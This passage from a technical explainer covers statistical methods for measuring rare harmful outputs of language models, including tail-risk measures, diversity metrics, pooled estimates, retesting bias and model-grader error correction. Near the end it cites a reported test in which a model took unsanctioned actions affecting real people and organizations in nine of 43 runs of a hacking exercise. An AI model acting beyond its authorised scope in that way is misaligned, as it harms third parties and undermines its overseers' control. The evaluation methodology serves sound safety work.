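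The same results show that expected shortfall depends on the scale. When the researchers also calculated it from the combined harm scores before stretching them, ten of the 11 models fell between 0.962 and 0.998, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B swapped ranks. Stretching a scale can't change which model has the worse quantile, as long as the scores stay in the same order. Expected shortfall makes sense only if a ten-point difference means about the same anywhere on the scale.

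It also takes many more samples than an average. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a variance formula that gives, for low scores,

standard error ≈ (standard deviation of the capped scores)/(α × √n)

where the evaluator first lowers every score above q(α) to q(α). For model A, matching the precision of an average takes about 20 times as many responses at the 1% level and about 140 times as many at the 0.1% level. Grading errors matter more too. By another bound in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, errors that average δ points per response can shift expected shortfall by up to δ/α. At the 0.1% level, an average error of 0.01 points could shift it by 10 points.

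For agents that work in several steps, Bourigault and colleagues try to reduce the sampling needed to estimate expected shortfall. Complete runs rarely reach the steps where the worst outcomes arise. If the evaluator can restart the agent from any step, they can run a small pilot to find which steps most affect expected shortfall, then use the remaining samples there. Bourigault and colleagues tested this with stored response probabilities instead of live models, on workflows in which a language model answers a question and then repeatedly reviews its answer.

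On 50 multiple-choice questions, the basic method was less accurate than sampling all steps equally for two of six models, because the pilot sometimes missed rare outcomes. Blending the method's allocation with one based on how often the agent visits each step cut the squared error for both models to less than a tenth of the error from equal sampling. On questions about financial reports, focusing on the tail was no better than focusing on the average, and usually slightly worse. Many of those workflows failed so rarely that expected shortfall moved exactly with the average, as the proof predicts.

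### A guarantee for the tail

Chen and colleagues go beyond measuring expected shortfall and offer a way to keep it below a target. Their method works on any measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, which includes the ordinary average. It filters a model's responses without retraining the model:

1. Collect several responses to each of a set of calibration prompts, and have people rate how harmful they are.
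2. Score the same responses with a cheap automated grader.
3. For each possible cut-off on the automated score, discard the responses above it and record the worst human rating among those left.
4. Choose the highest cut-off at which an upper confidence limit on the expected shortfall of these worst ratings stays below the target. All stricter cut-offs must pass as well.
5. In use, sample responses until one scores below the cut-off.

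With enough calibration prompts, the filtered model meets the target with 95% confidence even if the automated grader often disagrees with people, though a poor grader makes the filter discard more responses.

A test of the method used Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts from a public collection for studying toxic text, with 6,000 prompts for choosing the cut-off and the rest for checking it. The method met its targets for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. However, an existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it served as the automated grader.

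The guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so it could fail if users start asking for different things. It is also hard to extend to rare harm, because the worst 0.1% of 6,000 prompts is only six prompts, compared with 600 for the worst 10%.

### The worst of k responses, and success on all k

Someone who generates many responses may care most about the worst one. If a share F(t) of responses score t or less, the chance that the worst of k independent responses scores t or less is 1 − (1 − F(t))^k. Angell and colleagues' test with 10,000 answers per request is a measure of this kind.

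| Number of responses (k) | Average worst score, A | Average worst score, C | Median worst score, A | Median worst score, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 32 | 52 | 33 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

In batches of 1,000 responses, C's average worst score is better than A's, even though C's worst response is usually a disaster. The 37% of batches without a disaster have worst scores of around 50, which pull the average up. Averaging even the worst scores over repeated tests can therefore hide disasters.

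The all-k-succeed rate is the chance that every one of k attempts succeeds. For a prompt with success probability p, it is p^k, and the evaluator averages this over the prompts. It differs from pass@k, which is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Two agents can both be 90% accurate even if one has a 90% chance of completing any task, while the other always completes 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

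| | Same 90% chance on every task | Always the same 90% of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one success in 8 attempts | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Success on all 8 attempts | 43% | 90% |

Pass@k suits a user who can recognize a good answer and discard the others, while the all-k rate suits one who has to rely on the agent every time. If success means avoiding harm, the all-k rate is one minus the chance of at least one harmful response in k attempts. The rate also depends on the score threshold for success. C is more likely than A to produce 100 responses in a row that all score above 40 (90% versus 10%), but A is more likely to produce 1,000 in a row above 20 (65% versus 37%).

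### Standard deviations and tail frequencies

The simplest measure of lost coverage is the ratio of standard deviations:

standard deviation of the model's scores / standard deviation of the reference's scores

With A as the reference, the ratio for C is 8.26/15, or 0.55. This shows that C's scores have narrowed, but not whether C lost good or bad outputs. A model whose scores were the mirror image of C's around the same average would have the same standard deviation and therefore the same ratio, even though one response in 1,000 would be exceptionally good instead of disastrous. Disasters also make a model look less narrow. Without them, C would be model B, which has a ratio of 0.53.

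A ratio of tail frequencies fixes this by comparing one region at a time:

share of the model's outputs in the region / share of the reference's outputs in the region

| Scores | Model A | Model C | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or less | 0.003% | 0.10% | 32 |
| 20 or less | 0.04% | 0.10% | 2.3 |
| 40 or less | 2.3% | 0.10% | 0.04 |
| Above 95 | 4.8% | 0.88% | 0.18 |
| Above 100 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.06 |

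These ratios are noisy when events are rare. In samples of 1,000 responses from each model, about 48 of A's and 9 of C's would score above 95. The ratio would be about 0.18, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.09 to 0.38. Hardly any of A's responses would score 20 or less, so the evaluator couldn't calculate a useful ratio for that range.

A more basic problem is that scores don't describe content. A model could match the reference's share of outstanding responses exactly even if its outstanding responses were all the same story.

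### Precision and recall for generative models

Researchers who study image generators use two measures that compare the outputs themselves:

precision = share of the model's outputs that fall within the reference's range

recall = share of the reference's outputs that fall within the model's range

Here the range, or support, means everything the source can produce. A model that draws flawless portraits of very similar people has high precision and low recall, while one that draws all kinds of people badly has low precision and high recall. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) applies both measures to text, but describes this work as early-stage.

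The evaluator has to estimate each range from a sample of outputs. Evaluators usually run each output through a trained network that turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar outputs lie close together. They then treat the areas around the sampled points as the range.

A single rare output can inflate recall if the range runs from the lowest to the highest score in a sample of 1,000. Without a disaster, C's range typically runs from about 50 to 102 and contains 89% of A's scores, so recall is 89%. A single disaster stretches the range down to 10 and raises recall to 98%, although C hardly ever scores between 10 and 50. Disasters also lower precision, since they usually fall outside A's sampled range, but only by 0.1 percentage points.

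Recall also doesn't measure frequency. A model that produces some kind of output a thousandth as often as it should can still have perfect recall if that output appears in the sample. Other coverage measures compare both where outputs lie and how densely they cluster, so they are closer to tail coverage as defined here.

Neither kind is very reliable. In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä and colleagues (2025) tested the existing measures with simple checks that had precise pass criteria, and every measure failed many of them. In response, *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes two new measures and applies the same checks to them. When it reran the checks on the older measures, seven of the original verdicts changed, apparently because the random samples differed. With 1,000 points per sample,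 chance can therefore decide whether a measure passes a check.

### Entropy and semantic diversity

If an evaluator can sort outputs into kinds, entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its outputs over them:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of outputs of kind i. With natural logarithms, e raised to the power of the entropy is the effective number of kinds. Ten equally common kinds give exactly 10.

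Entropy gives very little weight to rare kinds. Suppose a model produces ten common kinds of story, each 9.9% of the time, and ten rare kinds, each 0.1% of the time. The effective number of kinds, calculated from entropy, is 10.6. If the model stops producing the rare kinds, this number falls only to 10, although half the kinds have gone. A plain count would fall from 20 to 10, but a sample of 1,000 stories would probably miss three or four of the rare kinds even if the model could still produce them. Entropy also falls by the same amount whether the ten lost kinds are original plots or insults to the reader.

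Most text doesn't sort neatly into kinds, so Karouzos and colleagues measure similarity with embeddings. One of their measures is the average distance in meaning over all pairs of responses to a prompt:

semantic diversity = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To compute the Vendi score, take the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between responses and scale them to add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy. It ranges from 1, when all the responses are identical, to the number of responses, when they are all unrelated. With 16 responses per prompt, the base version of Olmo 3 averaged about 3.4 and the fully trained versions about 1.8.

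Diversity measures can move in opposite directions after training, as wording and meaning did in the Olmo 3 creative-writing results. Measures of meaning and contradiction can also disagree. On prompts about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity of meaning, but a model trained to detect contradictions still found more contradictions than agreements among its answers. This can happen because texts on the same topic can have similar embeddings while taking opposite positions. However, Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or just inconsistency.

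An average over pairs also barely changes when a model stops producing a rare output. If one response in 1,000 is completely different from the rest, only about one pair in 500 includes such a response.

### Scores that flatter poor imitations

Measures that compare whole distributions give common outputs the most weight, so they can rate a bad imitation highly. In *Grade Inflation in Generative Models* (2025), Nguyen, Li and colleagues showed this with generated tabular data, such as measurements of rice grains. They plotted pairs of columns and compared the real points with the generated ones. The table shows three of their five examples. Every score has a maximum of 1, which means a perfect match.

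| Score | Very poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.981 |
| Earth mover's | 0.124 | 0.982 | 0.949 |
| Jaccard | 0.870 | 0.811 | 0.834 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.803 |
| Eden | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.853 |

The correlation score measures only whether the two columns are equally correlated in both datasets, and many different patterns have the same correlation. The earth mover's score measures how far the generated points would have to move to match the real ones. The Jaccard score measures how much the two sets of points overlap. These three scores each rank one of the bad fits above the good one. The Kullback–Leibler score ranks the fits correctly but separates them less clearly.

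Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problem to giving every data point equal weight, which lets dense regions determine the result. To compute their Eden score, they draw contour lines around both sets of points, as on a map of hills, and measure how much the sets overlap in each ring between two contours. They then average the rings, so a sparse outer ring counts as much as the peak. They asked 20 people with technical backgrounds to choose the better fit in 13 pairs of plots, and 80% of them agreed with Eden more than with any other score. This test somewhat favours Eden, because Eden disagreed with at least one other score on every pair, and they asked people to consider all the contours.

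Giving sparse regions equal weight is a sensible way to cover the tail, but Eden wouldn't catch rare harm. Its outermost contour leaves out the sparsest 5% of the distribution, which could include all of C's disasters. Nguyen and colleagues tested Eden only in two dimensions and warn that it may give misleadingly low scores in higher dimensions.

### Uneven performance across groups

A model can also lose coverage by serving some topics or users badly. The worst-group score is the lowest average score in any group of prompts:

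worst-group score = minimum over groups of (average score in the group)

In the earlier example where one prompt in a hundred carries all the risk, the overall harm rate is 0.1%, but the worst group's rate is 10% if the evaluator has put those prompts in their own group.

The minimum group score exaggerates differences when groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups of 100 prompts, the worst group will still score about 84% on average, by chance. Shrinking the group scores towards their average before taking the minimum reduces this error but could also hide an exceptional group, as it did with Clemente. Testing the apparent worst group again on new prompts avoids both problems.

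Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure unevenness with a score called Harmony. They divide a benchmark into k groups of questions on which the model's answer probabilities are similar. Group i contains a share wᵢ of the questions and has accuracy aᵢ, and the overall accuracy is μ. They then calculate

pᵢ = wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), rescaled so that the pᵢ add up to 1

Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k)/log k

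The value b sets how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the overall accuracy. Harmony is 1 when all groups are equally large and equally accurate. It falls when a few groups dominate the benchmark or when some groups' accuracy is far from the overall accuracy.

Across the 19 benchmarks studied, Harmony varied more from model to model on those where its average was lower (correlation −0.79). An average score on such a benchmark may therefore summarize one model's performance well and another's badly. Larger Qwen and Llama models tended to perform less evenly than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models tended to perform more evenly. As training of two OLMo 2 models continued, Harmony fell and then rose steadily while overall accuracy changed only slightly, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change in how evenly the models performed.

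Harmony doesn't show whether the unusual group does better or worse than the others. If three of four equally large groups have 90% accuracy and the fourth has 30%, Harmony is 0.79 under the researchers' rule for setting b. If the fourth group has 100% accuracy instead, Harmony is still 0.79. The worst-group score is 30% in the first case and 90% in the second. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend Harmony as a supplement to the results for each group.

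### Choosing what to compare with

A coverage measure that uses a reference is only as good as that reference. Model C has lost nearly half its spread compared with A, but it seems to have lost none compared with B, where the ratio is 1.03.

Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can hide a gradual loss of spread. If each model keeps 95% of the previous model's spread, every comparison looks harmless, but after ten generations only about 60% of the original spread remains. Comparing every model with the same fixed reference shows the total loss. A base model is a convenient reference because it isolates the effect of later training, but some of its variety is wrong answers, which developers want to remove.

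Human text is the natural reference for a model that is supposed to reflect human variety, but the evaluator has to choose whose text to use. A single human writer would also look narrow beside a collection by thousands of authors. Such a collection is still a fair reference for a model that millions of people use in place of many different writers.

Human text also contains abuse, fraud and dangerous instructions, and a model with full coverage would reproduce these at the rates at which people write them. For most purposes, an evaluator should therefore measure coverage only among acceptable outputs:

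coverage ratio = share of the model's acceptable outputs in the region / share of the reference's acceptable outputs in the region

Suppose 2% of human answers to a question are abusive and 5% give an unusual but sensible opinion. A model gives no abusive answers and gives the unusual opinion 1% of the time. A general diversity score would count both changes as losses. Among acceptable answers, the unusual opinion's share has fallen from 5.1% to 1%, a coverage ratio of about 0.2. The evaluator can report the disappearance of abuse separately as a reduction in harm.

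Deciding which outputs are harmful takes judgement, and careless decisions can hide lost coverage. If the grader marks unfamiliar dialects or unpopular opinions as harmful, the evaluator will count their disappearance as an improvement. People from the affected groups could help catch this by checking a sample of the excluded outputs.

In some uses, the reference should include harmful outputs. A model that imitates users for safety tests has to produce hostile and deceptive requests about as often as real users do, and a model that writes training examples for an abuse filter needs to cover rare kinds of abuse. A missing harmful tail is a fault in these models because the tests or filters built from their outputs will miss the same cases.

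## Errors that enter during analysis

An evaluator can misestimate rare failures during analysis even after drawing a large sample from the right prompts, with a model that shows no sign of recognizing the test. The most likely causes are ordinary, useful steps: smoothing noisy rates, rechecking failures and using a model as the grader. Each can make a count of rare failures wrong by a factor of about eight or more.

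### Counting dangerous prompts from pooled estimates

Suppose an evaluator has 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and wants to know how many prompts have a harm probability above 5%. The raw rates are noisy. A prompt with a true rate of 2% has about a 1.5% chance of producing six or more harmful responses in 100, which would put its raw rate above 5%.

A hierarchical model reduces this noise by estimating all the prompts together and shrinking each rate towards the group average. For yes-or-no outcomes, a simple version is

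pooled estimate = (c × m + s)/(c + n)

where s is the number of failures in n responses, m is the group average, and c sets the strength of the pull. The effect is the same as adding c imaginary responses that fail at the average rate. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this formula with c = 2 to predict a system's success rate on a new benchmark from a few results. If prompts really do have similar rates, a much larger c gives more accurate estimates.

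In this example, the true rates follow a beta distribution with an average of 1% and c = 100, so the share of prompts with a rate above t is (1 − t)⁹⁹. The evaluator knows this distribution, which is the best case for pooling.

| Method | Prompts above 5% |
| --- | --- |
| True rates | 62 |
| Raw rates | 149 |
| Pooled estimates | 8 |
| Average count over posterior draws | 62 |

The raw rates overcount dangerous prompts because noise spreads the rates out, while the pooled estimates undercount them because posterior means vary less than the true values. A pooled estimate exceeds 5% only if the prompt fails at least ten times, and about 57 of the 62 dangerous prompts fail fewer than ten times.

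For a low threshold, pooling instead overstates how many prompts exceed it. Even a prompt with no observed failures gets a pooled estimate of 0.5%, so all 10,000 prompts seem to exceed a threshold of 0.4%, when only about 6,700 do.

The remedy is to count over posterior draws, which are sets of plausible true rates given the data:

1. Draw several thousand sets, each with one plausible rate for every prompt.
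2. Count the prompts above the threshold in each set.
3. Report the average count and the range that contains 95% of the counts.

This works because it keeps the uncertainty about each prompt. A prompt with five failures has a pooled estimate of 3%, but there is about a 6% chance that its true rate is above 5%. About 155 prompts have five failures, so they add about ten to the average count and nothing to the count of pooled estimates above 5%. In this example, the 95% range would typically run from about 48 to 76.

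Posterior draws don't identify which prompts are dangerous, so finding them takes more sampling. About 305 prompts fail five or more times, and they include roughly 43 of the 62 dangerous ones. The evaluator can collect new responses to those 305 prompts and judge each prompt by its new responses alone, so that the failures that led to its selection aren't counted again.

A low value of n/(c + n), the weight that the pooled estimate gives to a prompt's own data, is a warning sign. Here the weight is only one half. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) shows that in a normal model the corresponding weight equals the reliability of the raw estimate, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. It also notes that an average weight can hide large differences in precision, so an evaluator who has sampled some prompts much less than others should check each prompt's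 weight.

### What a heavier-tailed prior changes

Counting over draws gives the right answer only if the assumed distribution, or prior, is about right. The beta distribution above makes very high rates practically impossible. A prompt that fails 50 times in 100 gets a pooled estimate of 25.5%, and almost none of its draws are near 50%.

A heavier-tailed prior allows for such prompts. Under the one used in the table, 99% of prompts have rates that follow the same beta distribution as before, and the other 1% are equally likely to have any rate from 0 to 100%.

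| Failures in 100 responses | Pooled estimate, original prior | Pooled estimate, heavier-tailed prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| 50 | 25.5% | 50.0% |

Much like a Cauchy prior for batting averages, the new prior leaves estimates for ordinary prompts unchanged and stops shrinking those for exceptional prompts toward the average. But it also includes an assumption about the tail. The extra 1% alone implies about 95 prompts above 5%, so the evaluator should estimate that share from the data instead of fixing it in advance. If two reasonable priors give very different counts of such prompts, the evaluator needs more responses to determine the number.

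Counting posterior means is unsafe even with a flexible prior. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) studies priors that let the data determine the number of groups, and also notes that shrinkage can compress the distribution of the estimates.

Some statistical models rule out exceptional prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meanings into clusters and gives every prompt in a cluster the same success rate. This is reasonable for estimating overall performance without treating near-duplicate prompts as independent evidence. But if one prompt in a cluster of ten fails half the time and the others never fail, the model would give all ten a failure rate of around 5%. Posterior draws wouldn't reveal the exception, because each draw also gives all ten prompts the same rate.

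### What current guidance says about extremes

Government bodies now recommend hierarchical models for AI evaluation, and their case is strong. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for data in which responses belong to questions, questions to subjects, and subjects to broader domains. Ordinary tests ignore much of this structure and need 20 to 30 results per group, but evaluators often have fewer because a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars. A hierarchical model lets results on one reasoning benchmark inform the estimate for another.

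A hierarchical model also handles groups of very different sizes. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domains' rates. An evaluator could get a similar figure by averaging those two rates, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that this wouldn't give a reliable standard error.

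*HiBayES* does address one kind of extreme result. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, models mostly solved a task every time or never. A standard statistical model fits this pattern poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues recommend one that gives each task its own success rate. Evaluators of harm should do the same, since some prompts may produce harmful output nearly every time.

However, *HiBayES* presents shrinkage as a benefit and doesn't discuss counting the tasks beyond a threshold. The thresholds it does discuss are limits on a model's overall score. Some of its example priors would also suit rare harm poorly. One makes it unlikely that the standard deviation across domains exceeds 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If the average harm rate were 1% and the standard deviation 0.2, a domain two standard deviations above average would have a rate of only about 1.5%. A handful of failures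 would be too little data to override that assumption, though the thousands of responses per domain in the examples could.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives more attention to rates near zero. It describes a newer method from the same institute that stops sampling once the interval around an estimate is narrow enough. In nine tests, the method would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because early stopping could miss rare events, the method treats intervals as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%.

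By default, it then stops when the interval is narrower than one percentage point. An interval from 0 to 0.9% would qualify, although it includes rates of both 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000. The extra caution also applies only near zero, so harmful responses have to be scored as 1 and harmless ones as 0. If the scores were reversed, the average would be near 1 and the extra caution would not apply.

Pilditch warns that shrinkage can make intervals near 0% or 100% contain the true value less often than they should. In a simulation with moderately varied items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples rather than a faulty model, but an evaluator who needs a firm upper limit should also report an exact limit calculated from the raw count.

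The summary of guidance from NIST makes a similar case. It reports that a related kind of model, fitted to the results of 22 language models, often measured uncertainty more precisely than simple averages did but required more assumptions. The summary also plots the distribution of estimated question difficulties. Such a plot is useful for finding odd questions, but because the estimates are shrunken, it will tend to understate how much the true difficulties vary.

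Hierarchical models are also useful for data on harm itself. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) fitted one to 82,256 harmfulness ratings, adjusting for differences between prompts and in how severely annotators rate. The paper compares the eight LLMs by their expected harm, which is an average. It also reports how often each LLM produced any harmful content, a measure that doesn't depend on the pooled estimates.

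### Retesting only the prompts that failed

If 10,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful response and an evaluator runs each one once, about 100 will fail. If the developer then changes the model and the evaluator reruns only those 100 prompts, about one will fail even if the change had no effect. The change would still seem to be 99% effective.

This is regression to the mean. Nearly all the flagged prompts failed by chance, and the other 9,900 are no safer. Running those 9,900 again would produce about 99 failures.

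The size of the illusion depends on how unevenly the prompts share the risk. A prompt with harm probability p gets flagged with probability p and then fails again with probability p, so with no change to the model

failure rate on retest = average of p² / average of p

| How the prompts share the risk | Flagged | Fail again | Apparent improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 100 | 1 | 99% |
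| Beta distribution from the pooling example | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| 200 prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 prompts always fail, the rest never | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Retesting is therefore informative for repeatable bugs but nearly useless for scattered failures. As with models D and E, running each prompt once doesn't show which kind of failure a model has. Pooling gives the right answer here, although it misled the evaluator about the tail. For a prompt with one failure in one try, the formula with m = 1% and c = 100 gives 2/101, or about 2%, which matches the second row.

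A few more runs per prompt don't solve the problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times at temperature zero and found that, for several models, a large majority of prompts showed no failures. It warns that such results can make a model's safety look more robust than it is. If every prompt failed 1% of the time, independently on each run, about 97% of prompts would pass all three runs, and those prompts would still account for about 97% of the total risk.

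A "before" figure is suspect if it comes from the same responses that the evaluator used to choose the prompts. The remedy is to collect fresh responses from both versions on those prompts. With one fresh response to each of the 100 flagged prompts, the old version and the useless fix would each produce about one failure, so the apparent improvement would disappear. However, one response per prompt is too few to measure a fix that works. With 100 fresh responses per flagged prompt, the old version would fail about 100 times in total, and a version with half the risk would fail about 50 times.

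That comparison covers only the flagged prompts, and developers may have trained the new version on them. A fresh run of all 10,000 prompts with both versions also gives about 100 failures for the old version and 50 for the new one. The difference is about four standard errors, and it includes any new failures the fix caused. If the full set is too expensive, a random sample of the prompts that passed is the next best choice.

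A control group works for fixes that apply to individual prompts, such as a filter for certain requests. The evaluator splits the flagged prompts at random, applies the filter to one half and reruns both halves. If about 1% fail in each, the filter has done nothing. Retraining affects every prompt at once, so the control has to be a fresh run of the old version.

### Graders that raise false alarms

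Model graders make evaluations of a million responses affordable, but a grader that is excellent for common problems can be useless for rare ones. Take a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a grader that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million responses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
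| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The measured rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged outputs are actually harmful. Progress also becomes very hard to detect. If a new version halves the true rate, the expected number of flags falls only from 1,090 to 1,045, a drop of about one standard error of the difference.

The same grader would estimate the rate of a common harm well. If the true rate were 10%, it would measure 9.1%. With these error rates, it overestimates harm when the true rate is below about 1% and underestimates it above that.

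Statisticians have long known how to correct for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches. In the example, the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000. The evaluator estimates both error rates from a calibration set, a collection of responses that people have also labelled.

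When harm is rare, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the false-alarm rate makes the result badly wrong. An evaluator who assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.09% gets a corrected harm rate of 2.1 in 10,000, while one who assumes 0.11% gets a negative rate.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² × v(1 − v)/m₁]/(v − f)²

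In this formula, r is the measured rate in n responses, h the corrected harm rate, f the false-alarm rate and v the sensitivity. The calibration set has m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses. When harm is rare, the last term is negligible because it is multiplied by h², and the middle term dominates unless m₀ is very large. The table shows the standard error with a million graded responses and 100 harmful calibration examples.

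| Harmless responses with human labels | Standard error of corrected rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 11 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.5 in 10,000 |

The true rate is 1 in 10,000, so even 100,000 human labels leave an error larger than the rate. Even with unlimited graded responses, a standard error of 10% would require about 12 million harmless examples. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the labelling between harmful and harmless examples according to which kind reduces the error most, which here means about 1,000 harmless examples for every harmful one.

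Having people check every flag takes much less work. Reviewing the 1,090 flagged responses would leave about 90 confirmed cases. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated rate of 100 per million, with a standard error of about 11%. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add only ten cases.

This method depends on the grader's sensitivity, which is hard to measure on real traffic. Only about 1 in 100,000 of the unflagged responses is harmful, so a check of 10,000 of them would probably find none. The evaluator therefore has to test the grader on known harmful responses, which may be easier to recognize than the ones it misses in practice. If the true sensitivity were 45% instead of 90%, the real harm rate would be twice the estimate. The confirmed cases still support a lower limit on the harm rate, whatever the sensitivity.

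### Corrections that don't carry over

A correction for one model may be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when evaluators reuse the same calibration to compare models. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels carry no information.

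In one test, two graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology questions, one grader had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler found a case in which the shared correction confidently favoured the less accurate model. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was farther from the truth than the raw one.

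Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. This is good advice, but a high J isn't enough when harm is rare, because the false-alarm rate also has to be small compared with the harm rate. The grader in the example above has a J of 0.899, far better than any in Fiedler's main test, and its raw measurement is still eleven times too high.

Small differences between models in the grader's false-alarm rate also matter when harm is rare. Suppose two models have equal harm rates, but the second discusses dangers more openly when it refuses, so the grader wrongly flags 0.12% of its harmless responses, compared with 0.10% for the first. Correcting both models' scores with the 0.10% rate would overestimate the second model's harm rate by about 2.2 responses in 10,000, which is more than twice the true rate.

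Fiedler finds that another method, PPI++, works better when the grader is poor. It starts with an estimate from each model's human labels and refines it using the grader's results. For rare harm, however, 10,000 human labels would contain one harmful response on average, so the starting estimate is little better than an ordinary count.

The wording of the grader's instructions also affects the measured harm rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions, using one grading model on responses from six models. DeepSeek V3's measured harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording alone, with the structure and framing of the instructions unchanged. Harm at these rates is not rare, and measurements of rare harm are more vulnerable to such changes. If rewording raised the false-alarm rate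 from 0.1% to 0.2%, the number of flags in the example would nearly double. An evaluator should therefore fix the wording before seeing the results and repeat the calibration after any change.

Many evaluators skip the correction and run statistics directly on a model grader's raw scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes this practice as part of "the status quo in the wild west of AI evaluation".

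### Graders that avoid extreme scores

A grader that gives scores instead of labels could hide the tail of a distribution by avoiding the ends of its scale. If it halves every response's distance from 70, a disastrous response that deserves a 10 gets a 40. The evaluator would find no responses below 20 from model C, although one in 1,000 should score that low. For model A, the share below 40 would fall from 2.3% to 0.003%.

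The grader may be compressing scores if it hardly ever gives very low ones, even to deliberately terrible responses. The ratio of the two models' standard deviations would not reveal this, because the grader compresses both equally. The evaluator can test for compression by mixing in responses of known severity from across the whole scale and comparing the grader's scores with those of people.

If the grader compresses scores consistently, the evaluator can correct for this by moving the threshold. In this example, a grader's score of 45 corresponds to a true score of 20. But if the grader gives 40 to both clumsy and dangerous responses, no threshold can separate them. It would work better to ask the grader a yes-or-no question about the specific harmful event and have a person check the responses it flags.

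If the evaluator picks the responses that one person scored lowest as test examples, some of those scores will be low by mistake. The grader's scores would then be less extreme on average, even if it used the whole scale properly. The evaluator could avoid mistaking this regression to the mean for a fault in the grader by collecting fresh ratings from several other people.

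## What an evaluation report should state

Most readers cannot repeat an evaluation, so they depend on what the evaluator publishes. A test with no harmful responses could mean a harm rate below 1 in 10 or below 1 in 100,000, depending on how many responses were tested. Developers and outside testers already publish most of the figures needed to interpret such a result, but they don't always publish them all for the same result.

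### What developers publish now

The most useful published results give a count, a denominator and the conditions of the test. OpenAI reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks, and explains where the tasks came from and what each severity level means.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Anthropic's generally available models, is another good example. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Readers can use these counts to calculate a rate of 21%, with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 36%. They can also see from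 the description that the rate applies to a hacking exercise with those safeguards off.

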